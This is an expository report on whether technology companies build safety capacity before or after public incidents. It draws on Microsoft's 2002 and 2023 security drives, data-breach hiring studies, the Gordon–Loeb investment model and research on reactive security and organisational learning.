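# Safety investment at technology companies before and after incidents

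## What safety investment is and how to date it

Technology companies spend money to keep their products from harming people. Software makers pay engineers to find security flaws before criminals do. Social networks pay staff to remove fraud and threats, and developers of self-driving cars pay analysts to study near-crashes. AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, pay researchers to test whether those models could do serious damage. This report is about whether companies pay for this work before or after something goes wrong, and whether the order makes a difference.

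Whether a company invests before or after an incident matters mainly because safety work is slow to start. A company that begins hiring on the day of a scandal may wait months, sometimes years, before the new staff are of much use, and its customers face the same risk in the meantime. Waiting still has an advantage, because after an incident the company knows which danger is real, while money spent beforehand may guard against the wrong one. Comparing the two approaches requires knowing when a company spent money and what it bought, and both are harder to establish than they seem.

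### What the money buys

Safety capacity means the people, computing power, tools and decision rights that a company devotes to preventing harm from its products. On internet platforms, much of this work is called trust and safety, which involves writing and enforcing rules against abuse, fraud and harmful content. Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 current and former members of the profession for *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, and point out that most of its members work outside content moderation. They write policy, investigate abuse, advise on law or build detection software, often under job titles that don't mention safety. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) cites a professional association's estimate that more than 100,000 people work in the profession worldwide.

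Four parts of safety capacity should be described separately because a company can raise one while cutting another. Employees know the product and can change it. Contractors, who work for an outside firm, mostly handle high-volume work, and a company can add or drop them quickly. Computing power matters most at AI labs, where safety researchers need the same chips as the teams building the next model. The fourth part is authority, above all the power to delay or stop a launch. Authority doesn't show up in wages or headcount, and a large team without it can do little except advise. Shulruff and Menking's interviewees described having heavy responsibility but limited autonomy, and said some colleagues saw them as a cost or an obstacle to new products.

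The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* makes a similar division. It is a voluntary code that makers of the most advanced AI models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to provide staff, money, information and computing power to the people who manage serious risks. The code treats responsibility separately from these resources. A large company can meet the requirement on responsibility, for example, by giving the job of monitoring risk to an executive who does not also run research or product development.

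The parts can also substitute for one another. One of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees recalled the execution videos that the Islamic State group circulated around 2014 and 2015. When moderators took down one copy, users uploaded another. The interviewee thought a thousand more people would not have caught them all, so the team asked its engineers for a tool that would find every matching copy at once. A staff count would miss that investment. Headcount can also stay steady while a company cuts its safety tools. *Content Moderation Futures* gives Meta's figure of 40,000 people in "safety and security", but also describes Meta's January 2025 announcement that it would greatly reduce its automated detection of harmful content.

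### Five dates

Five dates establish the order of events in each case: when the harm occurred, when staff learned of it, when the public learned of it, when the company committed resources, and when the new capacity began working. The third is the exposure date, the day a harm becomes widely known outside the company. Ramp time is the period between a public commitment and capacity that is trained, equipped and in use.

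The choice of date for a safety investment matters a lot. In an invented example, a messaging company announces in June 2021 that it will hire 200 fraud specialists.

| Date | What happens | Distance from the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Harm occurs | March 2020: fraudsters begin using the app to rob elderly customers | 15 months before |
| Staff know | September 2020: an analyst describes the fraud in an internal memo | 9 months before |
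| Company commits resources | June 2021: the company announces the 200 hires | – |
| Public knows (exposure date) | October 2021: a newspaper reports the fraud | 4 months after |
| Capacity works | June 2022: the team is trained and has its tools | 12 months after |

The company can truthfully tell reporters in October that it acted four months before anyone asked. A customer who lost savings in the spring of 2020 can also truthfully say that it acted more than a year late. If the company repeats its June announcement in October to answer the newspaper, a researcher working from press coverage may well record the spending as a response to the scandal.

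Incident-driven investment is safety capacity that a company commits after a harm or failure there has become public. Anticipatory investment is safety capacity that a company commits before it has had a serious public failure of the kind the capacity guards against. By these definitions the 200 hires are anticipatory, which may seem generous, given the memo. The definitions use the date of public exposure because outsiders can usually find it, whereas the date on which staff knew tends to emerge years later, in a lawsuit or a leak, if at all. The drawback is that a company that quietly reacts to a problem it discovered privately can appear to have anticipated it. Where the earlier date is known, it should be reported beside the classification.

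Only incidents of the kind an investment guards against count in deciding whether it is anticipatory, so a company with a long record of privacy scandals can still make an anticipatory investment against election interference.

Regulators already separate some of these dates. Under the European code, a company's report on a serious incident must give the start and end of the incident. The report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, of the company becoming aware that its model was involved. Researchers seldom have this much information. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) compared job advertisements at 1,435 organisations that had suffered a data breach with those at roughly 87,600 that had not. The study could date each breach only by its announcement, and laws in some American states allow 30 to 60 days between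 noticing a breach and reporting it. The paper also cites research suggesting that firms choose busy news days to announce breaches.

Uncertainty about dates apparently makes little difference to an average over many firms. Bana and colleagues found that breached firms became 2.1 percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job in a given month. The estimate was 2.2 points when they left out the month of the announcement and the month before it. For a single company, the same uncertainty could make a prompt response look slow.

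Their results also give a first idea of ramp time. The increase was 1.3 points in the quarter that began with the announcement and 3.4 in the following quarter. So even the advertisements lagged, and it takes longer still to have a trained employee with working tools. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) studied attempts to improve how companies work, in more than a dozen cases from car making to telecommunications. It put the delay between effort and result at a few months for simple processes, such as the output of machines in a workshop, and at several years or more for complex ones, such as product development. Safety work includes both kinds, since teaching reviewers to apply an existing rule is like the workshop case, while redesigning a product so that it no longer needs the rule is much closer to product development.

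Repenning and Sterman treat capability as a stock that investment builds up and neglect runs down. The fifth date therefore marks only when a capability begins. Machines wear out, procedures go stale and people leave, so a team that was effective in June 2022 may no longer be effective in 2024. Capability declines slowly at first, which makes cuts tempting because the savings are visible before the damage is.

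### Why the numbers mislead

A single headcount can cover very different jobs. "Safety and security" at a large platform may include engineers, contract reviewers and lawyers, and a change in the total does not show which group grew. Data from job advertisements can instead undercount safety work. Bana and colleagues could see only posts that a firm advertised in its own name, so their data missed security work done by outside contractors. No common rule requires companies to count the same way. The international standard for trust and safety, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — The safe framework* (2025), groups the work under product development, governance, enforcement, improvement and transparency, but its scope excludes recommendations on public reporting. People who try to count safety researchers at AI labs also have to decide whom to include, and their totals differ accordingly.

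A rise in safety investment can also reflect growth across the whole company. In the six months after a breach, the firms in Bana and colleagues' sample posted 31% more cybersecurity advertisements than in the six months before, but their advertisements of all kinds rose by 26%, so cybersecurity's share of the total barely changed. A company that doubles its safety staff while doubling everything else has not changed its priorities, though keeping safety in step with growth may still be worth doing.

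Announcements cause a different error, because they date a company's commitment without showing whether useful capacity followed. Facebook's 2017 pledge to enlarge its safety and security staff is an example. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), writing about computer security in American hospitals, distinguish substantive from symbolic adoption of a practice and argue that the difference affects how much a firm gains from its spending. Bana and colleagues compare the two to a home alarm and a sticker saying that the house has one. In their own data, they count cybersecurity hiring as substantive and hiring in law and public relations as symbolic. After a breach, the chance of advertising each kind of job rose by 2.1 percentage points, but the number of advertisements rose significantly only for cybersecurity.

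That division is rough, because a lawyer who makes sure that victims hear of a breach promptly helps them, and a security analyst whom nobody listens to may do very little. Still, it lets readers test an announcement by asking which of the new hires could have prevented the incident. Publicity seems to affect whom firms hire. Bana and colleagues found that when a breach drew a sharp rise in news coverage and online searches, firms moved their hiring towards cybersecurity and away from law and public relations.

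The hardest problem is accounting for accidents that never happen. Repenning and Sterman found that most organisations reward people who rescue a project at the last minute over people who prevent the emergency. Prevention is also hard to study, because early safety spending that succeeds produces no exposure date. Anyone who collects cases from famous incidents will therefore find incident-driven investment almost everywhere, since companies that spent early and had no accident are left out. Including companies with no known incidents helps only a little, because they may have been careful or lucky, or may have had failures that nobody noticed. Bana and colleagues believe that the vast majority of data breaches go undetected and unreported.

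The usual remedy is to compare many similar organisations over several years, so that luck evens out. Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* describes one such comparison, of the security investments and breach records of 2,386 American hospitals over five years. Too few companies make the most advanced AI models for a similar comparison. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European code assumed that its rules for such models would bind only about five to 15 companies. With so few, one lucky or unlucky company could reverse the result, so most of the evidence has to come from case histories.

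### When the accident happens to someone else

Learning from others' failures, when a company changes its practice because of an incident elsewhere, is a middle case. Suppose a competitor of the invented messaging company reads the newspaper story in October 2021 and hires 50 fraud specialists of its own in December. The competitor has had no public failure, so its spending counts as anticipatory, but an incident prompted the hiring, which might never have happened without the story.

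There are two ways an incident at one company can lead a competitor to invest in safety. *No Firm Is an Island*, a study of how organisations learn from failure, describes people inside other firms who study a serious failure to avoid repeating it, and bodies with influence over a whole industry that draw their own lessons and press its members to change. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, because the competitor's managers may have acted out of alarm at the incident or because a regulator contacted them. Ashraf (2022), in *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance Evidence from Data Breaches*, uses data breaches to examine the economic theory that bad news at one company can lead unaffected companies to take real action.

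If the theory is right, some of the firms without a breach in the statistics above will have hired security staff in response to a breach elsewhere, so comparing them with breached firms will understate how strongly incidents drive spending. Bana and colleagues worried that companies selling computer services may hire after a breach at another firm, so they repeated their estimate for service industries without the information sector and got a similar result. That check addresses the suppliers but not competitors that hire after reading about a breach in the news.

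The middle case also matters for any forecast. If companies learn only from their own failures, every company has to have one before the whole industry is careful. A single failure may be enough if they learn from each other's, and the later companies can then invest early without having foreseen the danger themselves. The record for each company should therefore show whose incident came first and measure the delay from the date that incident was exposed. On that measure the competitor took two months. Internal documents can sometimes show that the spending was decided before the incident was exposed. If the competitor's board had approved the 50 hires in August, for example, the October story did not cause them.

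## Microsoft's security drives of 2002 and 2023

Microsoft has twice reorganised its engineering around security after public failures, first in January 2002 and again in November 2023. The first drive is unusually well documented because the company published its cost, methods and counts of the flaws found in products built before and after it. The second provides a way to examine how much of the security capacity built during the first was still working two decades later.

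### The worms and the memo

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another. In July 2001 a worm called Code Red began spreading through Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's software for running websites. Microsoft dates its first warning to 13 July and cites a news report that more than 300,000 computers were infected within two weeks. In September another worm, Nimda, attacked IIS and also spread through email, shared folders and openings left by earlier worms. Redmond Magazine's *10 Years of Trust* (2012) describes Nimda as the final straw, with Microsoft's reputation at an all-time low.

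Microsoft already had some people working on security by then. In Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of trustworthy computing* (2022), a collection of staff recollections, the engineer Michael Howard describes a small team called the Secure Windows Initiative that helped product groups write safer code. The team did good work but could not serve the whole company, and product groups kept asking it the same questions. In October 2001 the security staff of .NET, Microsoft's new platform for internet software, showed Howard some bugs they had found. Because of these bugs, Microsoft paused work on .NET while its engineers took security training and looked for more. Even this early work was not done entirely ahead of incidents, since the ILOVEYOU virus had already spread through Outlook, Microsoft's email program, in 2000.

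Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, sent the Trustworthy Computing memo to all employees on 15 January 2002. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted it as the start of the company's third security initiative in a year, and thought it more likely to succeed than the others because it came from the top. Gates told staff to put fixing security problems ahead of adding features. The memo, which Microsoft has published in full, mentions the previous year's viruses, but Gates's main argument was commercial. He warned that people would not use the company's other work, including .NET, unless they trusted it. Howard recalls that the worms had already led some customers to reconsider using IIS.

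### The halt in Windows development

In February 2002 the Windows division stopped writing new code for its next server system, which Microsoft later named Windows Server 2003. Cherry (2002) reported in *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* that the suspension was planned to last one month, but the work took longer. Gates described in *Gates Memo*, an email to customers in January 2003, 10 weeks of training and code analysis during which 8,500 Windows engineers put their development work aside. Every Windows engineer received the training, as did several thousand engineers elsewhere in the company. They learned threat modelling, which means examining a program as an attacker would. Engineers found half of the bugs identified in the Windows review this way.

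Fisher (2002) reported in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* that the security effort had cost more than $100 million by July 2002, most of it from the pause in coding. Gates later said Microsoft spent more than $200 million on Windows security in all of 2002. If all 8,500 engineers stopped for the full 10 weeks, the pause took about 1,600 person-years of work. Nearly all of that work came from people Microsoft already employed, so a count of new security hires would have left out the largest part of the investment.

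### What the new process required

An emergency review improves only the code already written, so Microsoft turned the review into a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) sets out what a product team had to do at each stage of development.

| Stage | The product team's duties |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Obtain an adviser from the central security team, set security goals and agree the conditions for release |
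| Design | Identify the components that security depends on, list the points open to attack, and model the threats to each component and the defences against them |
| Implementation | Follow secure coding rules, scan the code with automated tools, test it with deliberately malformed input and review it by hand |
| Verification | Hold a "security push" once the software is complete, with further review and testing that includes old code carried over from earlier versions |
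| Release | Undergo a Final Security Review by the central team, two to six months before the software is finished |
| Support | Fix flaws reported after release, work out how they got through and correct the tools or training responsible |

Before release, people outside the product team carried out a Final Security Review. They questioned the team, re-examined bugs it had dismissed as harmless and, for major products, tried to break in. Lipner and Howard described the review as a way to show the team and top management how well the product would withstand attack, not as a simple pass or fail. If reviewers found a pattern of flaws, the team was supposed to return to the stage that had produced them and fix the cause.

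By March 2005 the process was becoming mandatory for software that handled personal information, ran in organisations or connected to a network, though a game for very young children could be exempt. In *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005), Howard said the requirement covered about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped. Engineers working on those products had to take security training every year.

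Microsoft deliberately kept the central team small compared with its engineering workforce. The team supplied tools, training and advice, while product teams remained responsible for their own code. In the 2022 collection, David Weston, who began as a tester trying to break into Windows, recalls once assuming that a company could keep hiring security engineers until its products were safe. He came to think there would never be enough of them, and that security depended on good engineering throughout the company.

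### How long protection took

With a worm, the first three of the five dates nearly coincide, because the harm is visible to staff and the public within days. Gates's memo came six months after Code Red and about four months after Nimda. The date the new capacity began working is less clear, because its parts arrived at different times.

eWeek lists Windows Server 2003, released in April 2003, as the first product built from scratch since the drive began. That gives a ramp time of 15 months from the memo to a major new product. The permanent process took about twice as long. Steve Lipner dates its launch to July 2004 in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, 30 months after the memo, although eWeek's timeline has Microsoft formalising it that January.

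The reviewed products needed fewer urgent repairs. Microsoft compared the security bulletins (public notices of flaws and their fixes) it issued over equal periods.

| Product | Without the new reviews | With them | Period compared |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | 40 | 9 | First 320 days on sale; "critical" or "important" bulletins only |
| SQL Server 2000 | 13 | 3 | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 |
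| Exchange 2000 | 7 | 1 | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 |

The fall for Windows is 78%, but Naraine, reporting on Lipner and Howard's later paper, gave 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a fall of 61%. The direction of the change is clearer than its size. The comparisons for SQL Server and Exchange are weaker evidence than the one for Windows, because a product may need fewer fixes once people have found its easiest flaws. Bulletins are also an imperfect measure of danger, since one notice can cover several flaws and a single unpatched flaw can be enough for a worm. Lipner and Howard thought it too early for conclusive claims. The security researcher Dan Kaminsky later provided some outside support when he tested Microsoft software with malformed input and found far fewer vulnerabilities than before.

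Customers had to wait longer for safer software than these dates suggest. In August 2003, 19 months after the memo, the Blaster worm spread through computers running Windows 2000 and Windows XP. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but many owners had not installed it. Both systems had gone on sale before the Windows halt, so reviewing the next version did not protect people who kept the old one. The review had also missed the flaw, which was present in Windows Server 2003. MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) had predicted in April "no let up in patching for several years", even though the new server system was Microsoft's most secure.

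Two later changes did reach computers already in use. In October 2003 Microsoft moved to a monthly schedule for patches, which made them easier for customers to plan for. In August 2004 it released Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free update. Lipner and Howard reported that security changes already planned for it eliminated a significant number of the flaws outsiders had found in earlier versions. People with ordinary Windows XP computers therefore waited about 31 months after Gates's memo for this broader protection.

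### The theft of government email

In May 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government began reading email held on Microsoft's servers. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. Those affected included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

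The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a panel of government officials and private experts that investigated major computer intrusions for the US government. When someone logs in to an email service, the provider issues a digital pass, called a token, and signs it with a secret key. The hackers had obtained one of Microsoft's keys and could sign their own tokens. The key dated from 2016 and was meant only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made it also work for government and business accounts. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

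Microsoft had intended to retire that key in March 2021. It changed the signing keys for consumer accounts by hand, and the procedure contributed to a major outage that year. The company then stopped changing them altogether. It had automated the task for business accounts but had not finished doing so for consumer accounts, and it had no alarm to alert staff when a key was too old.

The State Department noticed the intrusion on 15 June 2023 because it paid extra for detailed access logs, and it told Microsoft the next day. Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, made further repairs by early July and disclosed the intrusion on 11 July. On 2 November, less than four months later, it announced the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme meant to change how it built and ran its products.

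In a report published in April 2024, the Board concluded that the theft was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". It quoted Gates's memo and said the company had "drifted away from this ethos". It also cited a second intrusion, disclosed in January 2024, in which a group that the US government links to Russian intelligence read sensitive Microsoft email and later reached some of the company's source code. Microsoft had announced its new programme more than two months before that disclosure. The Board took the intrusion as a sign that the necessary changes were not yet in place.

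### The Secure Future Initiative

After the Board's report, Microsoft told employees that security was the top priority and tied part of its leaders' pay to security goals, according to Warren's *Microsoft overhaul treats security as ‘top priority’ after a series of failures*. The pay incentive gives leaders a reason to protect security work when it competes with new features. How strong the incentive is depends on how much pay is at stake and who decides whether the goals have been met.

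In April 2025, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) put the effort so far at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. That is about 31,000 years of work, roughly 19 times the estimate for the 2002 halt. The comparison favours the later programme, because the halt was only one part of the first drive and Microsoft had since become a much larger company. The 34,000 figure also combines portions of many people's time, so it is not a count of new staff. The next edition of *Securing our future* (2025), in November, gave a figure of 35,000.

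Microsoft calls its 2023 programme the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* rejects that description because the company kept developing its main products, whereas in 2002 it stopped. By Microsoft's own figures, the 2023 drive used far more labour, but the 2002 drive showed more clearly that security could override a product schedule. The Board had recommended something closer to the 2002 approach, asking Microsoft's leaders to consider giving security work priority over new features until the company had made substantial improvements.

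The newest figures mostly describe defences inside Microsoft. In November 2025, 99.6% of its employees and devices used login methods that resist phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away their credentials. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reported 99.97% for pairs of users and devices by July 2026. The company had also removed 1.4 million unused apps, cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources and built more than 350 automated methods of detecting attacks. These changes give attackers fewer ways in, but the figures don't measure how often attackers still succeed. The small remainder also matters, because Storm-0558 got into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through one engineer's compromised device.

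Progress against the programme's own goals looks slower. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having reached their target, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. The programme had 28 objectives in April 2025, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025). If that number has not changed, only about a tenth of the objectives had reached their target 32 months after the announcement. Many of the partly finished measures are already in use, so the whole programme has a longer ramp time than its individual defences.

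As part of the programme, Microsoft aims to move its critical products to new forms of encryption by 2029, before anyone has a quantum computer that can break the current ones. Attackers can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it once such a computer exists, so a company that waited for the first public failure could not protect data they had already copied.

### Did the first drive fade, or did Microsoft outgrow it?

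The Board's phrase about drifting away implies that the gains of 2002 faded for lack of maintenance. The decision to stop changing keys fits that account, since Microsoft accepted a security risk to avoid another outage and then left the risk in place for two years. But Gates had promised availability as well as security in his memo. He gave clear guidance on choosing between security and a new feature, but much less on choosing between security and keeping a service running.

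Other evidence suggests that much of the original capacity survived. Microsoft counted more than 8,500 security experts in January 2022, the year before the theft. In recollections it published that month, managers describe repeatedly revising the Security Development Lifecycle for cloud services, open-source code and AI. James Forshaw, an independent researcher who had studied Windows for most of the previous 20 years, thought exploitable bugs had definitely become harder to find over that period, though there were more places to look. The recollections appeared on an anniversary page on Microsoft's own website, so they are likely to favour the company. The record for shipped code was also mixed. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft shares progress on Secure Future Initiative* includes serious flaws in Exchange Server, one of the first products to go through the original reviews, among the incidents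 that preceded the new programme.

The alternative explanation is that products and threats grew beyond what the first drive covered. Gates's engineers mainly secured software that customers installed and ran themselves. With a cloud service, Microsoft also has to run the software safely every day, which includes replacing keys and watching for intruders. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, makes this distinction in the 2022 collection. The key theft was largely an operational failure, although the faulty check that widened the damage was a software error.

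This explanation doesn't easily fit Microsoft's competitors, which ran similar services and faced similar attackers. Investigators connect Storm-0558 to a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. Google afterwards rebuilt its identity system so that, wherever possible, it records each pass it issues and can reject forgeries. It also automated key replacement where it could. The Board found that Amazon and Oracle had also built stronger protections against forged credentials. These findings rest on the companies' own accounts to the Board. They show that suitable defences existed and that other large providers had adopted them, though they don't prove that those providers were safe.

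Microsoft had also recognised the change early. Scott Charney, who led its Trustworthy Computing group, wrote in *Trustworthy Computing at 10* in 2012 that security strategies had to evolve for a world of devices and online services. Microsoft seems to have largely kept the capacity it had built for writing secure code, but given too little priority to extending it to the systems it ran itself. The consumer identity system was more than 20 years old by the time of the Board's review, so it dated from around the time of the first drive. One of the first lessons Howard listed from the years since Gates's memo, in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building More Secure Software*, was to fix old code first.

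## Why firms wait, and whether early spending works better

Microsoft made its largest security efforts after public failures, in 2002 and again from 2023. A company that counts only its own costs may have good reasons to spend little until something goes wrong. Economists have worked out when those reasons hold, and management researchers have found other reasons for waiting that are harder to defend. Much of the evidence on whether early spending prevents more harm comes from American hospitals.

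### How much protection is worth buying

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information such as a customer list. In their model, v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra on security. L is the loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks. The firm's expected loss is vL, which it can reduce by spending an amount z.

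Spending z lowers the probability of a breach from v to S(z, v). Gordon and Loeb assumed that every extra dollar helps, that each helps less than the one before, and that no finite sum makes a vulnerable system perfectly safe. The firm's expected gain, after it has paid for the security, is:

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The firm should keep spending until one more dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss. That point depends on the shape of S, and Gordon and Loeb found it for two broad classes of S. In the first, S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how much protection the money buys. In the second, S = v^(αz + 1), and protecting very vulnerable information costs so much that the firm may do best not to protect it. For both classes, they proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%.

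ActiveCyber (2026) still describes the model as a widely applied benchmark. The 37% figure is a ceiling, and the best amount is often much lower. Gordon and Loeb also left open whether the ceiling holds for other shapes of S. They assumed that the firm already has some security staff and equipment, so it can add protection in small amounts. A firm that has to build a team from nothing also pays a fixed cost, which can push its best spending above the ceiling or make the investment not worth making.

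Suppose an attack is certain, so that v is simply the probability of a breach, and that a breach would cost the firm $100 million. Take the first class with β = 1 and α = 1 per $1 million, which means that the first $1 million of spending halves the probability. The best amount to spend is then:

z* = (√(αvL) − 1)/α

A firm that believes v is 0.02 has αvL = 2 and spends about $0.41 million. If an incident moves its belief to 0.5, αvL becomes 50 and it spends about $6.07 million. Its spending rises almost fifteenfold, though the true risk hasn't changed. The firm applied the same formula both times, but to an outsider it seems to have ignored the danger and then panicked. If it had believed that v was 0.01 or less, it would have spent nothing before the incident.

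One incident can justify much of such a change in belief. Suppose the firm thought its system was 98% likely to be sound, with a 1% risk of a breach, and 2% likely to be badly built, with a 50% risk. Its overall estimate of the risk of a breach was then about 2%. After a breach, the two possibilities become about equally likely, so the estimate rises to about 26% and the best level of spending to about $4.1 million.

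In the same example, a mistaken belief costs the firm more when it is wrong in one direction than in the other.

| True v | Firm's belief | Spending | Spending plus expected loss | Lowest possible total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | $0.41 million | $35.8 million | $13.1 million |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | $6.07 million | $6.4 million | $1.8 million |

Being wrongly confident costs a firm an extra $22.6 million on average, while being wrongly alarmed costs it an extra $4.5 million. A firm that thinks the two mistakes are equally likely should therefore lean towards spending more.

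### The case for waiting

Gordon and Loeb's model covers a single period, so it cannot show whether a firm should buy protection now or later. They took up that question with William Lucyshyn in *Information Security Expenditures and Real Options* (2003). A real option is the ability to put off an investment until the firm knows more, in this case about which dangers are real. They argued that a firm can therefore be rational to hold back part of its security budget until a breach occurs. *Optimal Timing of Information Security Investment* (Tatsumi and Goto, 2010) used the same approach to add timing to the Gordon–Loeb model.

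A hypothetical company shows why waiting can save money. It is about to launch a product that it will sell for five years. There is a 50% chance that a particular danger is real. If it is, it will cause one $3 million incident every year. A safeguard costs $6 million and prevents every incident once it works.

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---:|
| Never buy the safeguard | $7.5 million |
| Buy it before launch | $6 million |
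| Buy it after the first incident, if it works at once | $4.5 million |
| Buy it after the first incident, if it takes two more years to work | $7.5 million |

Buying a safeguard before launch costs less than never buying one, so a manager who considered only those two choices would buy at once. If the safeguard works immediately, waiting for the first incident costs even less, because half the time the danger is not real and the company never has to pay for the safeguard.

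*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) gave a more general defence of waiting. It modelled a computer network as a set of connected steps, such as getting from a public web server to the database behind it. An attacker chooses a route through the network and collects a reward at each valuable point. The defender divides a fixed budget among the steps, and spending more on a step raises the attacker's cost of using it.

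Barth and colleagues then compared two defenders. One knows the whole map in advance but must choose one fixed division of its budget. The other starts with no knowledge and, after each attack, moves some of its budget towards the steps the attacker used. They proved that, over enough attacks, the attacker earns on average almost no more against the reactive defender than against the best possible fixed plan.

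Reacting to attacks can work better than planning ahead when the planner has to guess which targets attackers want. Suppose ten targets look alike but only one is worth attacking. A defender who plans ahead and cannot tell them apart spreads the budget evenly, so the attacker's return is ten times what it would be if the whole budget protected the valuable target. A reactive defender soon learns from the attacks which target that is.

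The number of attacks needed can be large, however. In a network with 100 possible steps, all equally hard to defend, the formula in the proof limits the attacker's average extra profit to at most about 5% of the defence budget after 1,000 attacks. After 100 attacks the limit is about 21%, and after ten it is larger than the budget, so the guarantee is of very little use. Real defenders might learn faster than this worst case. Still, the result suits a bank that sees fraud attempts every hour much better than a company guarding against a rare disaster.

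Barth and colleagues also warned against overreacting to the latest attack. Their defender considers every past attack, giving less weight to older ones. Johnson, the hospital researcher, objected that advice to observe attacks first leaves out what an organisation learns by looking for its own weaknesses.

### When waiting costs more than it saves

The proof by Barth and colleagues assumes that the company can survive every attack, can see the attacks and can move its budget without penalty. They wrote that reacting is ill-suited to catastrophic attacks, because the defender gets no further round to use what it learned. In the five-year example, waiting is cheaper only if the first incident costs less than $6 million. If that incident cost $20 million, waiting would have an expected cost of $13 million, more than double the price of buying early. Gordon and Loeb also left catastrophic losses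 out of their model, a limit that matters for AI labs.

Waiting can lose its advantage if a safeguard takes too long to start working, even when each incident is affordable. If the safeguard takes two more years to work, the company suffers three incidents instead of one, and waiting costs as much as never buying. Reallocating a budget quickly does not solve this. In 2002 Microsoft reassigned thousands of Windows engineers within weeks, but its first major new product came out 15 months after Gates's memo.

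A third difficulty is that Gordon and Loeb's L includes only the firm's own loss. Suppose customers bear $2 million of each $3 million incident. Never buying the safeguard then costs the company $2.5 million on average, less than any other policy, while the expected total loss to the company and its customers stays at $7.5 million. Even after the first incident, the company would save money by not buying the safeguard.

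Hospitals may be partly in this position. *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* (2021) found no significant relationship between data breaches and hospital productivity, although it cites evidence that hospitals spent more on advertising and computer systems after a breach. Patients can still suffer fraud when criminals steal their records, and that cost does not appear in the hospital's accounts.

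### Why managers neglect prevention

Repenning and Sterman found that many real managers misread the results of their own decisions, unlike the manager described so far, who weighed costs correctly given what the company knew. A team under pressure can produce more by working longer, or by dropping maintenance, training and improvement. In one of their illustrations, managers want six more productive hours per person each week. Staff gain two by cutting breaks and four by doing less improvement work. The managers see all six and conclude that the pressure worked, overestimating its effect threefold.

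Output falls later, when the neglected process has deteriorated. By then the cause is months or years in the past, so managers tend to blame the staff and apply more pressure. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. Escaping it is difficult because people who are repairing a process are not using it to produce anything, so performance gets worse before it gets better. Managers who see the dip often decide the new method has failed and try another.

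Rewarding last-minute rescuers also affects who runs the company, because firms promote them and they then favour others like themselves. Repenning and Sterman's evidence comes mostly from factories and product development, so it does not show how common the trap is among safety teams. But safety work has the late benefits and slow decline that make the trap likely.

*Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management*, a 2010 simulation study, modelled organisations that expand their capacity to handle incidents only when the number, severity or cost of incidents rises. In the simulation, these organisations suffer from the delay in building that capacity and from a feedback loop that keeps managers from seeing the risk. Such a loop could arise because a firm with few people looking for intrusions will find few, and the low count then seems to justify the small team.

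Experience does not appear to stop managers from spending too late. *Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (Jalali, 2017) describes a game in which experienced professionals and graduate students managed a company's security spending for five simulated years. They divided the money among preventing attacks, detecting them and recovering from them, and each ability took time to build. Over 1,479 runs, the professionals understood these delays no better than the students did, but they were better at learning from repeated play to spend before attacks arrived. Real managers seldom get to replay the same five years, so they have less chance to learn this way.

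### Whether organisations learn from failure

The argument for waiting also assumes that a company will learn from the incident when it comes. Madsen and Desai (2010) studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit, where failures are "hard to conceal" (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010). They found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes and forgot those lessons more slowly. The size of a failure also affected how much organisations learned.

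*Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010) reports that Desai advised companies to study small failures and near misses rather than wait for disasters. A company that does this learns some of what it would learn from a disaster, with much less damage.

The statistics behind the finding may be unreliable, however. Researchers in this field usually predict each outcome from the running totals of past successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (2017) tried that method on random data built to contain no learning. The method still often produced statistically significant evidence of learning.

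Part of the explanation is arithmetic. When attempts are grouped by the number of failures before them, every group except the last must consist of successes followed by one failure, because that failure begins the next group. Risk therefore seems to rise as successes accumulate within each group. The method offsets this apparent rise with an estimated drop in risk after each failure, even when the outcomes are random.

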